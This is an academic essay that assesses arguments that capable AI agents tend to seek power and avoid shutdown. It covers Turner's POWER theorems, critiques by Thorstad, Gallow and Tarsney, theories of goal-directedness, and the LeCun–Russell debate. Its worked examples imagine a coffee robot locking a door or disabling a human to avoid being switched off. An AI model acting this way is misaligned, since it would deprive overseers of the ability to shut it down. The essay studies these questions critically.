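Here $s_t$ is the state after *t* steps, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 in that state's place and 0 everywhere else. The value of a policy is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore captures everything the agent can do from there.

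Power, on one well-known philosophical view, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The paper turns this into a number, written in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday notion:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from *s* when the reward function is *R*, and the average is taken over a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

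### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there for ever, or go to a hub that leads to three rooms, *A*, *B* and *C*, and stay for ever in whichever room it picks. Each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

In the shutdown state the agent collects the same reward $r_0$ at every step, so its POWER is just the average value of $r_0$. From the hub it can pick the best room, so its POWER is the average value of the highest of three random numbers:

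$$\text{POWER(shutdown)} = \mathbb{E}[r_0] = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{POWER(hub)} = \mathbb{E}[\max(r_A, r_B, r_C)] = \tfrac34.$$

Going to the hub is the better choice if

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{hub}} + \gamma \max(r_A, r_B, r_C) > r_0.$$

Because $r_0$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that staying on is best is therefore the average of the left-hand side:

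$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma) + \tfrac34\gamma = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}.$$

An agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to shut down as to stay on. As γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient, the probability of staying on rises to three-quarters.

The three-quarters figure does not depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four lasting states in 24 ways. The highest number falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18. A very patient agent goes to the state with the highest number, so it stays on in 18 of the 24 cases.

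A reward function's orbit contains every reward function made by reassigning its rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues say that staying on is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, staying on beats shutting down in at least as many cases as shutting down beats staying on. This definition allows for a tie, although the paper also gives conditions under which, in some orbits, staying on wins in strictly more cases.

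The general results assume a symmetry in which the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another. If the agent cannot reach those states in some other way, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. Exact copies are hard to find, and in the example the extra step through the hub is enough to prevent an exact match. The paper therefore adds a theorem about agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, for which only the states they end up in matter. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can reach thousands of others, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions.

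The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. An appendix describes a position from which the agent can reach three lasting states, and another from which it can reach only two of them. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the positions have POWER 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. But heading for the second position is optimal two-thirds of the time, because going through the first is a detour unless the agent wants the state reachable only from there.

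Shutdown in the proof also differs from death, because the agent keeps collecting reward afterwards. This makes sense only because the reward measures how well the world matches the goal. A machine whose goal is a quiet laboratory could do very well while switched off. The agent tends to avoid shutdown because it can't reach any other state from there, and staying forever in any other single state has the same drawback. By the same theorem, a robot that maximises average reward tends not to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room.

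### Splitting the shutdown state

The example treats shutdown as one state, but a machine can be off in many ways, for instance with a 3 or a 7 as the last digit in its memory. Suppose we divide shutdown into *k* lasting states with independent rewards, and let the agent choose which of them to end in. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the *k* + 3 lasting states, so a very patient agent shuts down with probability

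$$\frac{k}{k+3}.$$

This is a quarter when *k* is 1, a half when *k* is 3, and 97 per cent when *k* is 97.

Thorstad bases an objection on this. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, each corresponding to something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions make it best to enter. A defender who accepts this must also accept that building agents a Dreamland is an easy way to make them harmless. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand similar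 states can count as one, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

Besides the number of states, the calculation depends on two things, and the defender can appeal to both. One is whether the values of the states are independent. If the agent values all the ways of being off equally, *k* makes no difference and the probability of shutdown stays at a quarter. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it values them equally and a 10 per cent chance that their values are independent, 97 ways of being off raise the probability only to about 32 per cent. This seems reasonable for the pi machine, which computes no digits when it is off. But the defender is then relying on what the machine's goal is about, and must treat the rooms the same way. If the machine is equally indifferent between *A*, *B* and *C*, they also count as one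 state, and the probability of shutdown is a half.

It also matters whether the agent controls which off state it ends up in. If one of the *k* states is selected at random, shutdown is still a single option, whose value is the average of *k* rewards. For large *k* this average is close to a half, and the best of three rooms falls below a half only one time in eight. Dividing the shutdown state without giving the agent control over the result therefore makes it less likely to shut down. So Dreamland adds real options rather than just redescribing the old ones. The number of states depends on which differences the agent can bring about and which of those matter to its goal, so it can't be settled by how finely physics could describe a switched-off computer alone.

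Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example in which whether most rewards favor survival depends on what the rewards attach to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If rewards attach to the immediate action, most ways of assigning them make one of the other four actions best, and the player dies. If they attach to the screens the player could reach later, most ways of assigning them make it best to go down and live. Turner and Tadepalli think that goals about outcomes are both more worrying and more useful to build. Their usefulness is a good reason to count outcomes, since people generally want machines to get things done, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide the outcomes.

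### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument does not require agents to find the best policy, which real agents rarely do. In their version of Pac-Man, the player either meets a ghost and dies, or survives and gets an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The table shows, for various decision rules, in how many of the six the player is more likely to live than to die.

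| How the player chooses | More likely to live | More likely to die | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, strongly favouring better outcomes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A player that seeks the worst outcome avoids death as often as one that seeks the best. Players tend to avoid death because there are two ways to live and one way to die, not because they are rational.

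The theorem depends on retargetability. A way of choosing is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever some setting of its target leads to the first set, a rearrangement of that setting leads to the second. If *n* different rearrangements do this, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit lead to the second set as to the first. The proof matches every setting that leads to death with *n* settings of its own that lead to survival. In the example with the three rooms, *n* is 3, which is why the count was 18 to 6. The player that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its target doesn't change what it does.

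This no longer assumes that the agent is perfect, only that it is skilled. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a designer might reward the player for the keys, swords, torches and amulets it is carrying at the end. DQN, a learning method from 2015, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, so changing the items' values can't retarget it to another room. A method that explores the nearby rooms will stay for the key if keys are worth more and leave for the sword if swords are worth more, so swapping the two values retargets it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. If they are right, greater ability would strengthen the tendency to seek power.

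The example with keys and swords also divides the world differently, rearranging the values of four kinds of item rather than those of thousands of screens. This is closer to how designers specify what they want, but the result is weaker. Swapping the values of keys and swords shows only that at least as many value settings make the player leave the room as make it stay. When every screen has its own value, the ratio of leaving to staying is far larger, because far more screens are visible outside the room than inside it.

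### From counting goals to predicting agents

Even if most permutations of an agent's goal would keep it on, the agent acts on the goal it has. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of permutations. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even if swapping some of these values would have made it stay on. He thinks the worry is best understood as a claim about luck. If the agent could easily have had one of the permuted goals, then a developer who trains many such agents should expect many of them to resist shutdown.

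He answers with his own case, in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, helping her ranks highest in only 6 of the 24 ways of rearranging these numbers. The proportions are the same as for the machine with three rooms. But nobody would conclude that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would have raised it. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, neither of which works by rearranging numbers.

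This seems to me decisive against reading the count as a probability without further argument.

 

Turner and colleagues note that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering and does not follow from counting permutations. Thorstad (2024) makes a similar complaint about "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. A result that assumes nothing about the designers describes what might happen if they used no judgement, so it shows at most that they should use judgement.

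The reward in training changes a network's behaviour, but, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, the network need not end up pursuing reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by considering all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

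The example with the three rooms shows how much can depend on what training has settled. Suppose training has fixed the value of shutdown at *r*, but the agent has never encountered the rooms, whose values are still independent and uniform. A very patient agent then stays on with probability

$$1 - r^3.$$

This is 87.5 per cent if *r* is 0.5, but only about 27 per cent if *r* is 0.9. An agent that has learned to value shutdown highly will usually accept it, even though it knows nothing about the alternatives. The calculation also needs a way to weigh the goals that training leaves open, and here it uses the uniform distribution. A developer who knew that the agent extended its learned values to new situations in a predictable way would use a different distribution.

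Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that psychologists consider inadequate even for modeling human thought. He calls this the wise fool problem. It has less force against retargetability, which concerns only how an agent's choices change when its target does. An agent could reason in any way and still be retargetable, unless its reasoning led it to the same moral conclusions whatever target its developers set.

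### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes a good deal to Bostrom's defenders. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who always maximises expected utility and whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could be gets a number for how well it satisfies her. These numbers are drawn independently from distributions that have the same mean and are symmetric around it.

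For any single decision between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one option is survival and the other destruction. With three or more options a bias appears. If the random numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of Sia's expected utility for an option *A* is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

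where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that *A* leads to the world *W*. This equals σ if the outcome is certain, about 0.71σ if it depends on the toss of a coin, and 0.5σ if four outcomes are equally likely. Options with more predictable results have more extreme values, so they are more often the best, and also more often the worst. Gallow sees no general connection between predictability and the things on Bostrom's list. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than destroying it.

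When Sia faces a series of decisions, she also tends to keep her options open. If she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably wait. As with the three rooms, the reason is that today's prize is unlikely to be the best. Similar reasoning gives her a bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will certainly choose *a* if she changes them, but can choose *a* or *b* if she keeps them. She compares one random number with the higher of two others, so if all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

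But a tendency to keep options open can work against survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game and keeps her alive, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans is to take the safe option immediately, while many involve pulling the trigger at least once. Other things being equal, an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play. The safe option resembles the shutdown state in Turner's theorem because both close off all further choices, but the safe option guarantees Sia's survival.

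Gallow gets different results partly because he describes outcomes in more detail. In what he calls a grand world, the outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about. A machine calculating pi could therefore prefer not to stop and break humans down for their atoms, even if it could then resume with more processors. He thinks real decisions are like this, and that theorems such as Turner's use "small" worlds, which leave out what the agent did.

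The difference also affects Tarsney's argument for survival, which assumes that a surviving agent could sit still and get whatever would have happened without it. If being destroyed and sitting still count as different outcomes, that is no longer true, and survival doesn't simply add to the options the agent would have had anyway. Tarsney's broader notion of power may fill the gap. On this notion, one position gives at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries includes a copy of the other's set with the outcomes relabelled. He proves that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position. But it may not be more likely to do so unless the copy lies strictly inside the larger set, so that the agent could improve on it in every direction.

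Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so he can't always say which of two positions gives an agent more power. An example with four outcomes illustrates his proof. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, and thinks three outcomes perfect and one worthless, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, and thinks one outcome perfect and the rest worthless, gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. If all we know is that the agent's goals are random, we can't predict which kind of power it will choose.

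Tarsney thinks such comparisons matter less for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The prediction that agents will seek power is much weaker in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from such control, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

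These forms of power also need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that an agent could seek a better position from which to save the whales. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also discusses, deals with resources directly. In it, the universe consists of regions, and an agent does not mind draining the ones it is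 indifferent to. Getting from this model to the catastrophe claim requires assuming that the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, or cares too little about it.

### Which of the assumptions are metaphysical

These proofs don't refer to matter, brains or consciousness. Suppose the agent in the worked example is an immaterial soul, the shutdown state is oblivion, and the rooms are three different afterlives. The soul would still have a POWER of 3/4 at the hub and, if patient enough, would still avoid oblivion for three-quarters of reward functions. Denying physicalism therefore doesn't weaken the theorem's support for the usefulness and pursuit claims. The theorem has no bearing on whether anyone could build such an agent.

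The original theorem assumes a finite number of states, with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. It makes no difference whether these probabilities reflect real chance in nature. The result does depend on how the world is divided into states, and physicalism doesn't settle that. Even if everything is physical, the physical facts about a switched-off computer do not determine whether all the ways of being off count as one outcome or many under its goal.

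They also assume that goals attach values to outcomes. An agent might instead object to certain actions, such as deceiving its operators, even when they would do good. We can still treat such an agent as having preferences over outcomes if we count its actions as part of the outcome, as Gallow does, but then the simple argument that survival adds options no longer works as it stands. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would mean that no goal is certain to be convergent. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so a weaker tendency might remain. Developers who train against power-seeking would have grounds to reject the assumption that the two are equally likely.

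Moving from a count of goals to a prediction requires a claim about possibility, namely that an agent could easily have had the permuted goals. Thorstad's example of the old lady challenges this premise, which does not depend on what the world is made of. Something has to make some goals more likely than others, whether training, upbringing or a soul's own nature. If it makes goals that favour shutdown much more likely, the theorem is still true but no longer supports the pursuit claim.

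Finally, the proofs start from a reward function and derive behaviour from it. This order makes sense on a realist view of goals, where a system's goal is a fact about it that helps to explain what it does. If goals are only a useful way of describing behaviour, an observer who chooses a reward function to match what a system has already done can't cite that function as an independent reason for what it did. Some reward function will fit any behaviour, because every policy is optimal when all states have the same reward. The chosen function could still help to predict what the system will do next, provided that it continues to fit in new situations.

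## How much goal-directedness is enough: thermostats, torpedoes and chess engines

If every behaviour fits some reward function, then even a stone rolling downhill counts as maximising something, but that gives us no reason to expect it to seek power. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore requires a narrower definition of having a goal. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have looked for a single definition that covers both animals and machines, without first settling whether either has a mind.

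### Purpose as the correction of errors

According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and its goal to correct what it does next.

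*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) distinguishes machines that have purposes from machines that merely serve them. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose built into the way it works. A clock doesn't, even though it was designed for one, because its orderly movement doesn't head for any final state. Nor does a gun, which people can use to hit something but can also fire at random. Some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to.

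This classification is deliberately based only on a system's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure, so it is neutral about physicalism. If a soul steered the cat with the same corrections a nervous system would make, the cat would belong to the same class. Rosenblueth and his colleagues wrote that no qualitative difference between living things and machines had appeared so far, but a dualist could accept this about behaviour and add that cats also have experiences.

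The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel made the idea more precise. Nagel's system-property view has two conditions, known as plasticity (reaching the end by different routes) and persistence (staying on course). Tugby explains in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) that a persistent system need only make up for disturbances within a certain range.

Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If you drink a lot or sweat heavily, your kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and your muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, until the water content returns to that level.

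### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl passes both tests, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and comes back if you flick it away. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, so he added a third condition, orthogonality. This condition concerns the physical variables within a single system and is unrelated to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about intelligence and final goals.

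Nagel requires the variables that keep a system at its goal to be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. A marble in a bowl fails this condition because its position on the side of the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. Your body meets it because only the way your body is put together links how much you drink to how hard your kidneys work. Nagel also gave the example of the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms regulate the engine's speed. If you disconnect the governor from the engine, the arms can take any position at any engine speed.

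Bedau shows in *Goal-directed systems and the good* how hard it is to make this condition work. A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature depends on two independent variables, but it no more has a goal than an ordinary pendulum does. If we put a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, two independent forces bring the bob back to rest, but it still has no goal. And if we test the condition by taking the system apart, the marble in the bowl passes after all, because smashing the bowl also breaks the link between the force that displaces the marble and the force that returns it.

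Bedau concludes that philosophers were wrong to think complexity makes the difference. He thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits no one. If the marble and bowl were an organ that helped an animal keep its balance, the marble's return would serve a goal. This may well be how we use the word "goal", but it doesn't help much in predicting what machines will do. Suppose everyone who cared about pi died, and the pi machine had no interests of its own. On Bedau's account, the machine would arguably no longer have a goal, yet it would look for processors exactly as before.

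### Looking inside the system

Definitions based on behaviour also struggle with cases where the goal is never reached. A salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits waiting for a bird as well as waiting for a mouse. Tugby finds that the most obvious ways of defining the cat's goal by what it would have done, such as chase a mouse if one had appeared, either face counterexamples or become empty. He explores the alternative that goal-directedness is a real property of certain complex systems, a kind of power that doesn't reduce to patterns of behaviour.

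Okasha thinks the systems view has arguably failed, and would rather explain goal-directedness by something inside the system. Nagel had rejected two accounts of this kind. Against the intentional view, he pointed out that a tadpole turns into a frog although nothing that guides its development resembles a belief or desire. The biologist Ernst Mayr held the program view, and mainly had in mind an evolved program in the genes. Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a program but has no goal, and that we can tell what an animal is aiming at without seeing its program.

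Okasha rejects the last of these arguments because how we find out whether something has a goal is a different question from what makes it so. He objects instead that genes react too much to their surroundings for the genome to be a program, except metaphorically. He would keep the idea of an inner state, conscious or not, that represents the goal and helps bring it about.

This complaint about Mayr doesn't apply to computers, which literally run programs. A chess engine contains instructions for recognising checkmate and searches for moves that lead to it. Mayr devised his view for living things, but it fits the engine better than it fits the tadpole.

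### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that a larger physical structure around a system, which they call a field, always directs it towards its goal. A torpedo needs its electronics to home in on a ship, but the information about where the ship is comes from the sound spreading out from the ship. Because the sound covers a wide area, it can put the torpedo back on course after a current has carried it away. In the same way, sunflowers turn with the sun's light, and sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched.

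On this view, even a falling rock is goal-directed, because gravity guides it downwards. McShea and Babcock accept this in *Elusive but everywhere*, but they think goal-directedness comes in degrees and call the rock's negligible. Babcock and McShea (2024) add in *Agency as Internal Control* that a system's degree of agency depends on how many fields it contains and how deeply they are nested.

The convergence argument could still hold if this theory is true. A planning machine could act on information about power cables and operators even though it would get that information from outside, as the torpedo gets its information about the ship. External direction might make machines easier to control, since a torpedo that can't detect the ship has nothing to steer by, but that would help less with a machine that had already stored a map.

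McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) poses a more direct challenge. It argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that runs on pure logic will never be goal-directed. This argument is compatible with physicalism, and Babcock and McShea accept in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023) that whatever exists depends on the physical. A physicalist can therefore deny that some machines have goals. That denial would undermine the pursuit claim for those machines if choosing actions for their effects required wanting something. Chess engines suggest that it doesn't, because they choose moves by calculation and beat the best human players whether or not they have wants.

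### From a thermostat to a planner

A simple heating controller sets the heater's output *u* in proportion to the gap between the desired temperature $T^*$ and the actual temperature *T*:

$$u = k(T^* - T).$$

If you open a window, the room temperature *T* falls and the heater works harder. If you start to cut the power cable, the controller does nothing to stop you, although electricity is as useful for warming a room as processors are for computing pi. The usefulness claim holds here in a loose sense, but the pursuit claim fails because the formula has no term for the power supply and the controller can only turn the heat up or down. So a system can be plastic and persistent without any tendency to protect itself.

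An engineer could add that tendency directly. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps itself powered by returning to its dock when its battery runs low, but only because somebody programmed it to. The convergence argument is about self-protection that nobody programmed in. Even a machine built to keep itself stable may lack this tendency. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes the Homeostat, which Ashby built in 1947. Its four connected units adjusted the electrical currents between them so that the whole would resist disturbances, but nothing in it would have stopped Ashby from unplugging it.

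The homing torpedo copes with a more varied environment. A sophisticated one might predict the ship's path and steer towards where the ship is about to be, as the cat does with the mouse. But unless it also compared the results of several plans, it would not work out that it should save fuel or disable the crew who could recall it. Survival also serves its goal only until it reaches the ship, when it has to explode.

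Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a system is comparing plans. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan their routes, taking detours to reach prey even when they lose sight of it. Experiments showed that they were following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two stricter tests of whether an animal's action is goal-directed. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food after experimenters have made it stop wanting that food, the pressing is only a habit. To pass the second test, the rat must be able to learn that a different action now produces the food.

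Okasha finds the second test too strict, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without working out what would happen if it did this or that. But the test seems about right for the convergence argument. An agent that can't connect actions with their results could protect itself only if it had learned to by trial and error or if somebody had built in the habit.

A chess engine does compare results. In the traditional design, it considers a move, the opponent's likely replies and its own answers to them, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best prospects. Its play shows something like instrumental convergence. Engines guard their queens, win material and keep their pieces mobile because these help bring about checkmate from most positions, though they will sacrifice a queen if that wins the game. But they don't guard their power supply, which isn't on the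 board and which no legal move affects.

A queen is also useful only in chess, whereas electricity, money and processors help with chess, coffee and pi alike.

Finally, consider a robot that fetches coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is known for the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and this robot can take account of that, because its model of the world includes the robot itself, its battery and the people who might switch it off. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and that it succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody does. Locking the kitchen door would cut the risk of a switch-off to 1 per cent. Its chances of delivering the coffee with the door open and with the door locked are

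$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.941.$$

The robot locks the door if nothing else counts against it, even though nobody gave it a rule about doors or survival. It compares actions much as the chess engine does, but its model includes the robot itself. A capable planner could leave itself out of its model, as the theoretical agent AIXI does, and would then have no such reason to lock the door.

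The same reasoning, which doesn't depend on what the robot is made of, would lead it to charge its battery first, or to buy a second robot, if that improved its chances enough to be worthwhile. How long such steps stay useful depends on the goal. The locked door is of no further use once the coffee is on the table, but a robot that has to keep the office supplied indefinitely could use it every day.

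### Goals that end when the machine stops

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that people who expect machines to behave like this are projecting evolved motives onto them. In an essay for Human Progress, he points out that no chess engine resists being switched off just as it is about to deliver mate. He explains that the engine's goal covers only one game or even one move. Animals' goals persist from one situation to the next, which he attributes to natural selection.

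The chess engine's narrow model of the world is enough to explain why it doesn't resist being switched off, so the example doesn't show that its goal makes the difference. An engine that aimed to win as many games as possible over the next year still wouldn't resist if it considered only positions on the board. But if it could model its own computer and send messages to the operator, it would have a reason to ask for time to finish even if its goal were to win just this game. Once the model is wider, the period the goal covers matters because it determines how long the engine has a reason to stay on.

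Boudry's proposal for future machines doesn't depend on chess. He would give them goals of the form "Do X or optimize for Y only while you are running", always subject to further instructions. On one reading, this backfires. Suppose the robot's score is the number of coffees it delivers while it is running. If $c_t$ is the number it delivers at time *t*, and somebody switches it off after time τ, the score is

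$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} c_t,$$

which can only rise as τ gets later. The robot would lock the door to go on scoring.

On another reading, the robot considers only its chance of success if it stays on. That chance is 95 per cent whether or not it locks the door, so it has no reason to lock it. This is a real answer to the convergence argument, and such a goal is at least as coherent as a person's plan to have coffee tomorrow if they still want it.

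But the conditional goal can also make the robot ignore the risk of accidents that disable it. Suppose a short cut across a wet floor gives the robot a 50 per cent chance of short-circuiting, and a 96 per cent chance of success if it doesn't. A robot that disregards every case in which it is off will prefer the short cut, although its overall chance of delivering the coffee falls to 48 per cent. Engineers would have to make it indifferent to people switching it off but still careful about accidents.

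Boudry also suggests an explicit rule against resisting shutdown, under which any resistance sets the machine's reward to zero. Taken literally, this may be too weak. If the robot gets 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 if somebody switches it off first, a reward of zero for resisting is no worse than what it gets for complying. Unless it has already earned something it could lose, it has nothing to lose by trying. So the penalty must leave the robot worse off than shutdown would. Suppose resisting brings a penalty of *k* with probability *d*, and otherwise lets the robot deliver the coffee. Resisting is then worse than complying if

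$$k > \frac{1-d}{d}.$$

A *k* of 0.12 is enough if the penalty follows nine times out of ten, but *k* has to be more than 99 if it follows one time in a hundred. The rule also needs a definition of resistance that covers both locking a door in advance and talking the operator out of a shutdown.

A defender of convergence can accept that some version of these proposals would work. The argument applies to capable agents that can foresee and influence whether people switch them off, and whose goals extend past the point when that might happen. A machine with a suitable conditional goal is not such an agent, so it is not a counterexample. Bostrom's case for self-preservation already assumed that the final goal concerned the future.

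This reply is correct, but every exception narrows the range of goals and agents that the usefulness and pursuit claims cover. If engineers built only machines that disregarded the cases in which people switch them off, the argument would still be valid but would apply to no existing machine.

Whether engineers will restrict themselves in this way depends partly on what people want machines for. A robot that can run a café for a year is more useful than one that fetches a single coffee, but over a year, being shut down would often get in the way of its work. Boudry says that the goals we give machines should always be conditional and time-bounded, but this advice doesn't show that designers will follow it. The advice would also matter much less if we could rely on capable planners to accept shutdown without it.

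## Whether a drive to survive has to come from natural selection

One reason to expect machines to accept shutdown is that they have no evolutionary past. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, who were often violent primates. In their account, intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns and claws do, but the urge to survive comes from instincts that natural selection built into even the simplest nervous systems. They concluded that AI systems lack these instincts because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

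Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. His orthogonality thesis also implies that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. The disagreement is about what follows once someone gives a machine a goal.

### The coffee argument

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed when LeCun shared the essay on Facebook. Stuart Russell described a toy decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

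Zador asked why that should be the best policy. Unless the robot was all-powerful, people might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. Suppose the human would switch the robot off with probability *p*, and pressing the button removes that risk but leads others to stop the robot with probability *r*. Pressing is then better only if

$$r < p.$$

Russell's example sets *r* at zero. In most real situations *r* would be much larger than *p*, so Zador is right that killing people is rarely a good way to get coffee. But Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection is about which means of self-protection a robot would choose, and it does not refute the usefulness claim.

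LeCun mostly argued that designers would prevent the problem. He said they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could build a second machine whose only job was to stop the first. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. His example was Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had stopped maximising clicks after finding that this had bad effects. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarise the debate, thought it was about whether people can close the gap between the objectives they write down and what they value. By then the debate was no longer about evolution, since the need for safeguards doesn't depend on whether the machine evolved.

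LeCun argued that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, which is true of a robot with no other goal. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. But orangutans may simply have little to gain from dominance. The strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much the final goal depends on it. In the earlier example, locking the kitchen door raised the robot's chance of success by about nine percentage points, so the robot would go to a little trouble to lock it, but not a lot. A machine with years of work ahead of it could lose far more by being shut down.

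Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. In the magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't work like this. If you ask somebody for a cup of coffee, they don't start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She called the idea that an intelligent agent would do so "an assumption about the way intelligence works that isn't really correct".

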